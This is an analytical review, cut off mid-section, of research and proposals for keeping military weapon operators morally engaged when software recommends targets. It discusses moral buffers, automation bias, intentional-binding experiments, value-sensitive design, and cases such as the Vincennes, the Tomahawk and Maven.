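# Design and procedures to keep weapon operators morally engaged

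## What are these countermeasures for?

Weapon operators are morally engaged when they attend to the human stakes of a decision to use force and treat the decision as their own. Armed forces now make many such decisions through computer screens, often with software that finds or ranks targets, and critics fear that this makes operators feel less responsible for the deaths they cause. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and officers have proposed countermeasures that range from redesigning displays to rotating crews out of the job.

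Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the fear a name, the "moral buffer." In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), she examined weapons that need a human only when their goal changes. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she extended the argument to hospitals and other settings, and used the term for the psychological distance that an interface or an automated recommendation puts between people and the harm they do. Which people a moral buffer might affect depends on how a military carries out a strike.

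### One strike, from nomination to assessment

Suppose an intelligence analyst believes a warehouse holds enemy rockets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reconstructs what happens next in a NATO operation, using the alliance's doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

Before the analyst starts, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, has approved broad sets of targets, such as military storage sites, and the joint force commander has turned the political aims into military objectives. The analyst then studies the warehouse as one part of a larger supply system, which can take months. During vetting, staff check whether the intelligence is correct and whether the building serves the enemy as the analyst supposed. Validation covers whether destroying the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law of armed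 conflict and the rules of engagement permit it, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if nobody attacked it.

If the warehouse passes, one of the component commands (air, land, sea or special operations) nominates it for the joint target list. A working group reviews it again, and then it goes to a coordination board. There the commander meets with legal and political advisers, national representatives and officers from each component, and approves the target, rejects it or suspends it because there isn't enough intelligence. Specialists work out which weapon to use and how many, and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which covers the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. The commander weighs that harm against the expected military advantage, gives final approval and assigns the target to a unit.

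No one with a weapon is involved until this stage. The unit's planners repeat the earlier checks in finer detail. The crew, at their own screens, find the warehouse, fix its position, track it, select the means of attack, release the weapon and observe the result. In the battle damage assessment, analysts judge whether the strike achieved what the commander wanted. They can miss harm to civilians, particularly after an air strike, unless somebody checks on the ground.

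Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. A measure aimed only at the person who releases the weapon therefore takes effect after other people have made most of the choices.

Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, contrast this slower process with dynamic targeting, in which a force strikes targets that its planners had not located in advance or that emerged within the previous 24 hours. Fewer people then have to answer the same questions in less time. The three analysts expect that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to make most of these decisions.

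Software has also combined the screens. The American military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models mark a possible target in live video with a yellow box. A user selects the target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effects, all in one program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said this work used to take eight or nine systems. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the output of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff.

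Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that this person may be too little involved and may not think critically enough. At the extreme, the person rubber-stamps recommendations, approving them as a formality.

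### How a moral buffer forms

Cummings starts with the military psychologist Dave Grossman's view that resistance to killing falls as distance grows. Grossman reports that many soldiers have refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat, but he finds virtually no refusals among those who fire from afar. Screens add what he calls mechanical distance. Cummings finds the same pattern in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, whose volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the person, and 35 per cent refused when the person was somewhere else and out of contact. Milgram thought that people at a distance know about the suffering they cause but don't feel it.

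An automated recommendation also weakens the operator's scrutiny. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for, or heeding, contrary evidence. In a 1999 experiment that Cummings cites, Skitka and colleagues had 40 people watch gauges and perform a tracking task with an automated aid. Thirty-nine of them followed wrong advice from the aid, although they could have checked it against available contrary evidence.

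Automation bias is a failure of attention and does not necessarily affect conscience. Cummings links the two through people's tendency to treat computers as agents. Airline pilots, for example, ask of their flight software "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" People are most likely to attribute intentions to a system when it acts on its own and gives little feedback. Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that even they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. An operator who sees a computer this way can shift blame onto it.

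People also tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it than when they work alone, and Cummings suspects that the computer becomes one more member of the group. She suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision. The small Maven cell seems to fit her advice, but software now does much of the work that other people used to do, so it is unclear from her argument whether an officer in that cell would feel more or less responsible.

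In the last step, Cummings reasons that operators who no longer feel that a decision is theirs will come to see themselves as unaccountable for it. She moves quickly here between felt responsibility, which is a person's own sense of being answerable for an outcome, and accountability, which means being identifiable and having to explain or answer for a decision to someone else. A court martial can still try an officer who feels no responsibility. Her sources support the claim that operators may *believe* they are unaccountable, which is weaker than the claim that they are.

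Cummings's fullest illustration comes from hospitals. APACHE is a scoring system that helps identify when treating a patient has become futile, and its designers meant it for consultation only. But its recommendations have been consistently accurate, and she fears that overworked staff will come to follow them by default, so that a doctor could say the computer had made the decision to end life support. She describes this as a risk and reports no hospital where it happened.

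Cummings distinguishes moral buffers from moral disengagement, a similar concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura. In moral disengagement, people switch off the self-reproach that would normally restrain them so that they can do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is a property of an artefact or process, such as a screen or a recommendation, that blurs who did what. It can enable disengagement, but it might also be present when an operator has no wish to escape blame. The difference matters for remedies because designers can change a screen more directly than they can change an operator's motives.

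Cummings's paper reports no new experiment, and the studies it relies on examined situations different from the one she writes about. Milgram's volunteers obeyed an experimenter they took for a legitimate authority, whereas she is concerned with decision makers who hold authority themselves. Skitka's participants were not responsible for anyone's life. Friedman and Millett's students gave opinions in interviews. Automation bias is the best supported part of her argument. The claim that matters most here, that a particular interface lowers an operator's sense of responsibility for a death, has the weakest support because none of these studies measured that effect.

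### Four aims that can come apart

People who propose countermeasures tend to promise that operators will feel responsible, somebody will be accountable, and fewer strikes will kill the wrong people, and also that operational effectiveness will not suffer. Operational effectiveness is how well a force achieves its military aims, including how many valid targets it hits, how long it takes and how well it avoids losses of its own. A countermeasure can serve one of these four goals and do nothing for another, or harm it.

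In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings and calculate the rate in their heads or on paper during combat. Nothing in Cummings's account suggests that the crew took killing lightly. Even a controller with the strongest sense of responsibility could have misread that display, and adding the rate to it might have saved the airliner even if the crew felt no more responsible for their actions.

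Sometimes two of the aims coincide. During the Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and their displays were confusing and often incorrect. Their missiles brought down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A better display would have prevented wrongful deaths and spared the coalition losses.

The missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a harder case. It reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The site had once been military. The Chinese news article *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026) relays American press reports about the Pentagon's inquiry. According to those reports, an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed use, but recorded this in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. The analyst acted conscientiously,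 but it made no difference. The later reviewers may have been just as conscientious. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones.

The reports reflect less well on other staff. Some at US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which is very close to the textbook description of automation bias. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports a different account, given by CNN's sources, in which the targeting platform repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify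 old intelligence and officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts can be true only if they concern different people or different warnings. If CNN's sources are right, the staff had the information they needed but failed to act on it. A measure to strengthen moral engagement might have helped with that failure, but it would have done little about a database that nobody had connected.

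Accountability is also separate from feeling responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the US administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the inquiry's findings. Some of those involved may feel remorse for the deaths, but that does not give the families an explanation or establish who must provide one. Conversely, Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war ministers will bear the political consequences of strikes outside their control, and so will have to answer for decisions they never felt were theirs.

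The campaign that included Minab struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, which is remarkable if effectiveness is measured by the number of targets struck. Tollast and colleagues doubt that it should be, and they do not yet count the war as a strategic victory.

The aims can conflict even within a single remedy. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well have caught the school. It might also teach operators to rely on the software instead of looking for themselves, so that accuracy improves but they feel less responsible. Someone who cares only about civilian lives would accept that trade-off if the software proved reliable.

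Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, distinguishes moral responsibility from legal accountability, which existing command structures can assign. She regards it as a minimal expression of respect for humanity that someone should accept responsibility for a decision to take a life, and should know and be able to state the reasons for it. On that view, an operator's sense of responsibility is worth protecting even when it doesn't change the outcome.

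### Does emotion improve decisions about force?

Wilson, a lecturer in law, also believes that feeling makes decisions better, and her best argument is legal. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both rules depend on what is reasonable in the circumstances, which in war are unclear. Wilson argues that empathy and caution help people perceive nuances that no formula contains, and restrain violence when the facts are uncertain. *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who had a related worry in the early atomic age. He wrote that modern organisation can use people "like screws in a machine" in actions that they could not approve if they could imagine them. If he was right, operators who feel nothing have lost one of the few things that might make them stop.

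But strong emotions can also make people act worse in war. Wilson lists revenge killings, calculated cruelty and refusal of legitimate orders. A calmer decision maker would spare some of those victims. When the threat is real, hesitation can also get people on the operator's own side killed. Cummings herself grants that soldiers, police officers and doctors need some emotional distance to do their work. An operator who feels every death may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's moral beliefs.

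Wilson replies that AI is no more predictable than people, because nobody can fully see how it reaches its outputs. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to replace the operator with a machine, but it doesn't answer the more modest opponent who would keep human operators and only wants them calm.

She argues from law and philosophy, without experiments. The two camps may partly be thinking of different emotions. Anger at an enemy and concern for the family next door to the target would probably push a decision in opposite directions, and a vivid display could stir up either. It seems safest to treat emotion as a means and judge it by the decisions it leads to.

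### The families of measures

- Value-sensitive design: designers investigate the values of users and of the people whom a system affects, and build those values into the targeting software.
- Confirmation steps: the operator must actively confirm a choice before the strike can go ahead.
- Independent judgement: the operator commits to an assessment before seeing the machine's recommendation.
- Deliberate friction: designers or commanders add a step or a delay on purpose, so that a person has to think before acting.
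- Displays of human consequences: the interface puts the likely harm to people in front of whoever decides.
- Named sign-off: an identifiable person puts their own name to the approval.
- Review after strikes: crews and commanders go back over what a strike did and why they chose it.
- Rotation, rest and practice: commanders limit time at the screen and rehearse hard decisions with crews beforehand.

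## How would anyone know that a countermeasure works?

If an air force adds a confirmation step to its targeting software, operators could feel more responsible without making fewer mistakes. A test's findings therefore depend on what researchers record. So far, they have used ratings of responsibility, a time-estimation task, brain signals and counts of what people do.

### Asking people how responsible they feel

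Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. The cadets looked at a grid that showed groups of allied troops and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If they held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, they would kill the enemy, but in the hardest trials they might also kill 10 to 30 allies nearby. The software gave basic visual help in all three blocks of trials, and added a scale of the risk to allies in one block and a yes-or-no recommendation in another. After each block the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with basic help alone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation.

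Asking people to rate how responsible they feel is quick and direct, but their answers are easily distorted. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) note that people who have harmed somebody may play down their responsibility to escape blame. Officers might instead overstate theirs, because they know what an officer ought to answer. A countermeasure that keeps reminding operators of their responsibility could raise their ratings simply by teaching them the expected answer.

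### Estimating the delay between act and effect

To get round this problem, some psychologists use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between one's act and its effect as shorter than it is. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. Few participants would know which estimate makes them look good. People tend to give shorter estimates when they moved voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made them move. Researchers therefore treat a short estimate as a sign of a strong sense of agency, the experience of causing something through one's own action.

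Sense of agency is narrower than felt responsibility. A soldier can be fully aware of having pulled the trigger and still think the officer who gave the order should answer for it.

The psychologist Emilie Caspar used this method to study the effect of orders. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) tested volunteers in pairs who took turns as agent and victim. Agents could earn money by taking some from the victim or, in another group, by giving the victim a painful electric shock. They first chose freely and then followed orders from an experimenter standing beside them. In one of the experiments, agents estimated the delay at an average of 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 milliseconds after an order.

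In the earlier experiment, agents who had just been victims may have wanted revenge, and everyone chose freely before taking orders. Akyüz and colleagues removed both complications when they repeated the financial version online with 45 people. Their participants never played the victim, and some began with the free trials while others began with the forced ones. The orders came from a recording. Participants' time estimates still rose under orders, from 348 to 370 milliseconds. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the other player was real.

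Tests need to cover commanders as well as crews, because the person who gives the order may also be affected. In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a commander to the shock experiment and found signs of a weaker sense of agency in both the commanders and the agents who obeyed them.

### Cadets, officers and privates

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues then compared soldiers with civilians in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). For their first study, they recruited 80 men, half of them first-year cadets at the Royal Military Academy and half civilian students. The civilians gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions. It made no difference whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

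The second study analysed 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served about as long as the seniors. Only the seniors showed the civilian pattern. Caspar's team suggests that life under orders weakens the sense of agency even for free choices, and that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore it. If so, a military can teach a sense of agency, which would help anyone designing countermeasures.

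The evidence for this is thin, as the team partly acknowledges. Nobody followed the same soldiers over time, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers checked whether only cadets with a strong sense of agency last long enough to become seniors, and found that junior cadets who stayed showed a weaker sense of agency than those who left. But the seniors' estimates after free choices did not differ significantly from the junior cadets' estimates. The team also subtracted each person's own average from their estimates, which removes most of the information about whether one group gave longer estimates overall. It is safer to conclude that orders made less difference to junior cadets and privates than to conclude that these soldiers felt less agency in general.

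### The dispute over binding

Many psychologists now doubt that binding measures agency at all. Schwarz and Weller (2022), in *Distracted to a fault*, suspected that attention explains much of it. Someone who has to time a key press while expecting a tone must attend to both events, and this distraction alone could pull the time estimates together. They asked 54 people to time a key press or a tone by watching a clock hand. In some trials the hand also changed colour, which participants had to remember. They concluded from the results that attention may account for a large part of binding in clock experiments, regardless of intention.

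Caspar's participants estimated intervals instead of using a clock, so this criticism does not apply directly to them. But Schwarz and Weller consider findings from interval estimates even less robust. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research that attributes binding to the perception of cause and effect. If that is right, a short estimate may show only that a person noticed that the key caused the tone, which an operator could do without feeling responsible.

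Binding also matches poorly with what people report. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire in either patients or healthy volunteers. In the Salatino pilot, the recommendation lowered cadets' ratings by 25 points but left their binding unchanged. Binding was weaker in the pilot's morally difficult trials, but *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a later experiment by the same team with a similar task, found a stronger implicit sense of agency in such trials. A change in binding alone would therefore be weak evidence that a countermeasure works.

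### Brain signals

In their 2020 experiments, Caspar and colleagues also recorded the N1, a dip in the brain's electrical activity about a tenth of a second after a sound. They took a larger N1 to mean that the brain was processing the outcome of the key press more fully. In the first study, orders reduced the N1 in both cadets and civilians, from 9.2 to 7.1 microvolts. In the second, senior cadets had a larger N1 than privates, whether or not they were following orders.

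The N1 results do not match the time estimates. Orders changed only the N1 in junior cadets and only the time estimates in senior cadets, so the two measures can't both be tracking a single sense of responsibility. The N1 also varies with attention, age and education, and privates needed only an elementary school certificate, while the senior cadets had master's degrees. The tone followed every key press, including those that hurt nobody, so the N1 is a response to a sound and only indirectly to a person's pain.

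### Refusals, checks and time

Researchers can also watch what people do. In most of Caspar's experiments almost nobody disobeyed, so she could not tell whether a stronger sense of agency helps people to refuse. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, solved this by telling participants that they were free to refuse. Fifty-three officer cadets and 56 civilians watched live video of a victim's hand from inside a brain scanner while a voice ordered them to give shocks. They earned five cents for each shock they gave. In the part of the experiment that included time estimates, 62 per cent of cadets and 75 per cent of civilians refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of the trials.

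Cadets who refused more often tended to show stronger binding (a correlation of 0.43) and to report feeling more responsible (about 0.3). Feeling sorry for the victim correlated more strongly with refusal than either did (0.54 to 0.65). When the team compared trials instead of people, binding was weaker after a refusal than after obedience, though further statistical checks left that result uncertain. These correlations do not establish that making cadets feel more responsible would make them refuse.

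Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues measured what participants believed was actual killing. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how they gave 317 students ten ladybugs each and a machine that seemed to grind them up, though it was fake and no ladybug died. The students had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from it, and others operated it over a video link. Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer. Among the remote students, whether they thought the machine was nearby or across the country made no significant difference. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) adds that students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions, though perhaps they killed more because they felt less.

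The experiment supports Cummings's claim that remoteness makes killing easier, and it measured people's choices directly instead of relying on self-reports. But the students had no enemy to stop or comrades to protect, and they lost nothing by sparing a ladybug, so the count measures reluctance, not judgement. The video link also changed what students saw, what they heard and whether they were present, so a designer cannot tell from the result which of these to restore on a screen.

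Refusal counts have the same flaw, because someone who refuses every order gets a perfect score. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving people advice they know to be worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a drone simulation identified enemies and civilians, then received random feedback from an AI agent and could change their answers. How often they changed their answers to match the feedback measures their deference to the AI.

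Software can log which images an operator opened and how long each decision took. Such a log might have helped settle whether staff saw warnings about the Minab school, but it would not show whether anyone who opened a warning thought about it. Decision times are also hard to interpret. Cadets in the Salatino pilot took 4.6 seconds over the morally difficult trials and 2.3 seconds when an attack carried no risk to allies, but a slow answer could reflect careful comparison, distress or confusion.

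### Which evidence carries over to weapon operators?

Simulations with lay volunteers rank lowest as evidence. They can isolate a cause, because researchers randomly assign the interfaces, but the volunteers have no training, no commander and no career at stake. The overtrust experiment was not intended to model how militaries identify targets. Simulations with serving personnel are better evidence, since the participants know the rules and the culture. But *Robots in the moral loop* objects that most research on machine advice in moral decisions offers only two options, whereas a real commander can often wait or choose another weapon. Simulations with cadets rank between these two. Most of the military findings above come from one Belgian academy and from overlapping research teams, and few if any of the participants had operated a weapon in combat.

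Records of real operations are the most relevant evidence, because only they include real deaths, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a result. If a commander gives a new display to the most careful crew and that crew makes fewer mistakes, nobody can tell whether the display helped.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given weapon operators a countermeasure and measured both their felt responsibility and their operational effectiveness. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) came close in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, in which 36 cadets and officers played drone pilots. Responsibility ratings averaged 69 with AI advice and 75 without it, and were slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide instead of 15. The team recorded how often participants attacked, but had no measure of whether attacking was right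 in the morally difficult trials, and did not test a countermeasure.

The 2023 pilot included such a measure. With the recommendation, cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent with the risk scale and 94 per cent with basic help. Only the gap between 96 and 93 was statistically significant. Cadets felt much less responsible with the recommendation, yet their decisions were no worse. The software's advice was always sound, so the pilot doesn't show what would have happened when it was wrong.

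### Why proof from the field is rare

Imagine that 2 per cent of an air force's strikes are wrongful, and that a new confirmation step would halve this to 1 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) The air force assigns strikes by lot to the old procedure or the new one. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it is not. Statisticians represent those two requirements by the constants 0.84 and 1.96. The number of strikes needed in each arm is then:

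(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The trial would need about 4,600 strikes in all, with some 46 wrongful ones expected under the old procedure and 23 under the new. With 300 strikes in each arm, the air force would expect six wrongful strikes and three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Caspar and colleagues calculated that 22 people would give them the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of orders on time estimates. Each participant gave dozens of estimates in both conditions, whereas wrongful strikes are rare.

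A large war involves enough strikes for a trial. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, a rate that would provide enough strikes for both arms in two weeks. Finding out which strikes were wrongful is harder. If investigators detected only half of them, the trial would compare detected rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, and would need about 4,700 strikes in each arm. It would need even more if the same crews kept making the same mistakes. The capacity to investigate is also shrinking. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection went from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. A commander who believes that the step saves lives may also refuse to withhold it from half of the strikes.

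Exercises avoid some of these obstacles, because the organisers know which targets are false and can plant as many as they like. They would need only about 200 decisions in each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. But crews who meet a false target in one case in five will probably look harder than crews who meet one in fifty.

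## Can weapons-control software be designed around moral values?

In value-sensitive design, designers consider moral questions before there is a finished system to test. Batya Friedman, one of the researchers who interviewed students about blame for computer errors, began developing the method with Peter Kahn in the early 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design*, an account of the method, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of values as "the principles or standards of a person or society".

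Designers who follow the method carry out three kinds of investigation and return to each as the design develops. In the conceptual investigation, they define the values at stake and identify the direct stakeholders, who will use the technology, and the indirect stakeholders, who won't use it but whose lives it will affect. In the empirical investigation, they find out how these people understand and experience the technology. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features help or hinder the values. *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, also distinguishes the designers' values from the stakeholders' values and from those the technology explicitly supports.

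Cummings has used the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to show engineering students how the method works. The case is well documented because she and her colleagues also built and tested an interface for the missile.

### The Tactical Tomahawk

American ships could fire earlier Tomahawks at targets about 1,000 miles away, but nobody could change a missile's course after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk accepts new coordinates in flight. The Navy also wanted it to circle over an area until a target appeared, and expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. These changes created a new job for a controller, who watches the missiles in flight and decides which to redirect.

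In the conceptual investigation, the direct stakeholders are this controller and the commanders who give the orders. The indirect stakeholders include people who live near the planned target and near any target that might replace it. Redirection could save some of them, because a controller could steer a missile away from a building that civilians had just entered, but it could also kill people no planner had considered. Cummings fears that commanders will retarget missiles without the careful deliberation that went into older strikes, which took months to plan and couldn't be changed after launch. Whether redirection protects or endangers civilians therefore depends on how much the controller knows and how long there is to think, and the screen partly determines both.

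*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a two-screen research interface for controlling missiles. The right-hand screen held a map of the missiles and targets, and a time bar showing when each missile had launched, when it would hit and how long its fuel would last. The left-hand screen held a decision matrix and a chat box. The matrix listed the missiles down the side and the targets across the top. The number in a cell was the time left to send that missile to that target, and an empty cell meant that the missile could not go there. The chat box carried routine information, reports on the missiles' condition, and orders and questions from superiors.

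The main technical question was how much of the decision to hand to the computer. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain answered it with a diagram that Jens Rasmussen devised in the 1970s. Its steps go up one side of a ladder from the first alert, through gathering information, to a judgement at the top, then down the other side to the actions that carry out the decision. Between the steps, the diagram records what the decision maker knows at each point. Automation works as a shortcut across the ladder, so a designer can see what knowledge the operator will miss.

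Cummings and Guerlain combined the ladder with a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at level 10 it acts without human input. (The Patriot crews with their ten-second veto were working at level 6.) The two engineers gave the computer the job of finding every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, which is laborious but follows fixed rules. Choosing among those missiles can depend on information that the computer's formula would not include. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, and a commander might want to hold a missile back for it.

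They tested whether a recommendation would help with this choice by giving paper copies of the matrix to 64 students at the University of Virginia. Each student had about an hour and a half of training, passed a quiz on the symbols and then twice chose a missile for a newly discovered target. For one of the two choices, the matrix included the computer's advice, shown as circles that were darker for more suitable missiles. This advice was wrong for half of the students, because they had received intelligence that the formula left out.

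The students decided significantly faster with the advice, but were no more accurate overall. Those who got wrong advice made significantly more errors than those who got good advice. Cummings and Guerlain therefore left the recommendation out of their next prototype. The computer would find the available missiles and the controller would choose among them without advice, at least until the designers knew more about how controllers chose.

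Here designers gave up speed to protect human judgement, which is the kind of decision that value-sensitive design should produce. But the judgement they protected was narrow. The formula behind the circles included the time to impact, the priorities of missiles and targets, and each missile's ability to circle, but not the people on the ground. The students also only had to decide which missile to use, not whether to attack. Their errors are evidence of automation bias in trained novices, but the test did not measure how responsible the students felt.

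In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested the matrix separately by having 42 Virginia students control 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without it. They found the matrix useful but could not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance.

### What the chat box did to attention

For a more realistic test, Cummings ran simulations of the full interface with 42 Navy personnel. While they monitored and redirected missiles, they received questions in the chat box, such as how many targets had been destroyed or when the last missile would reach a certain target. She measured their workload by how long they took to reply, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) by the correctness of their answers.

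Cummings repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and that answering chat questions was the least important task. Many answered the chat anyway while an urgent retargeting problem waited. She classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the software had notified them of such a problem. Chatty people had lower overall scores for the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.29, and chattiness still predicted lower scores when she allowed for the other main variables.

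Cummings calls this analysis exploratory, because she planned it only after noticing the behaviour. The reported p-value (0.008) is also too low for a correlation of that size among 42 people. She probably counted several test sessions per person, which is weaker evidence than the same number of sessions by different people. Chatting may not have caused the low scores, since people struggling with the missiles may have turned to questions they could answer. But the behaviour is striking, because these Navy personnel had explicit instructions to do the opposite.

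Situation awareness did not differ significantly between busy and quiet periods. Cummings suspects that her questions were not sensitive enough to detect a difference, or that the chat box she used to measure awareness was reducing it.

As a remedy, she proposes software that holds messages back until the controller has finished a decision, but she also sees a drawback. A controller might never see two other ships discussing a minor weapons fault, and might then need to hand missiles over to one of those ships in an emergency.

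Any moral prompt added to a weapon operator's screen, such as a message asking the operator to consider who lives near a target, would compete for attention with the map, the fuel times and the orders. The timing of a prompt may matter as much as its content, because a conscientious operator who answers one at the wrong moment might miss the information needed to spare those people.

The empirical side of the Tomahawk work is one-sided by the standards of value-sensitive design. Cummings and her colleagues learned a good deal about how well people controlled missiles, but they did not report asking the controllers whether a redirected strike felt like their own decision, and the indirect stakeholders took no part.

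### The cartoon dog

In Cummings's best-known and much simpler example of a bad design choice, a military tool for planning missions represented its help feature with a happy cartoon dog. Its users were planning attacks that would certainly kill people, and she argues that the cheerful picture could make them feel more detached from those deaths. She anticipates the reply that planners are under great stress and a friendly picture might relieve it, but she thinks making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to do that.

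The dog shows why it helps to separate designers' values from those that a technology supports. The tool's designers presumably wanted it to be easy to use, and a help feature serves that purpose. Perhaps no one involved thought that planning deaths should be cheerful, but the picture set that tone anyway. A review of the tool's values would have given someone a reason to question the dog, which would have been easy to replace because a question mark could have opened the same help pages.

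Cummings offers no evidence that the dog changed anyone's decisions or feelings, and planners who saw it every day may have stopped noticing it. An experimenter could easily test its effect by giving two groups of planners the same task and showing the dog to only one group. Even if the groups behaved alike, one could still object that the picture is disrespectful to the people the plan would kill, since a test of planners' behaviour cannot settle whether the picture is appropriate.

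### USS Vincennes and the displays that followed

A display problem on the USS Vincennes had far graver consequences. When an airliner approached in 1988, the officers in the ship's combat information centre had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide what it was and whether to fire. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that five people at separate displays said the climbing aircraft was descending.

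The displays left operators to work out changes in altitude from memory and kept no visible history that would have exposed a mistake. The Navy's investigation focused more on the people than on the displays, and concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "an unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Psychologists who testified to Congress blamed predictable failures of judgement under stress, made worse by complex technology. These explanations are compatible. Stress weakens memory, so a display that relies on memory is most likely to fail in combat.

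A year earlier, the commander of the USS Stark had made the opposite mistake. He judged an approaching aircraft harmless and did not fire, and American sailors were killed. After the two disasters, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its designers could not simply make officers slower to shoot, because that would have risked repeating the mistake made on the Stark.

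The researchers began by measuring how officers performed with existing displays. Six pairs, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes in which 11 to 14 aircraft or ships needed close attention. Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment. The officers carried out only half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. They forgot whom they had warned, and they warned aircraft that were still in their own country's airspace. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in these baseline tests also misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, the same error made aboard the Vincennes, even though no lives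 were at risk in the tests.

The TADMUS team then built an experimental display to reduce the load on memory. One panel plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so an officer could see at a glance whether it was climbing. It also showed the range of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's. Another panel listed the actions due and already taken. A third showed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, and the assumptions behind that view. An officer who believed an aircraft was a threat might see that this view assumed it was armed, and could send a friendly plane to look. The team wanted the software to organise information and leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

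Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two peacekeeping scenarios with the new display and two without it.

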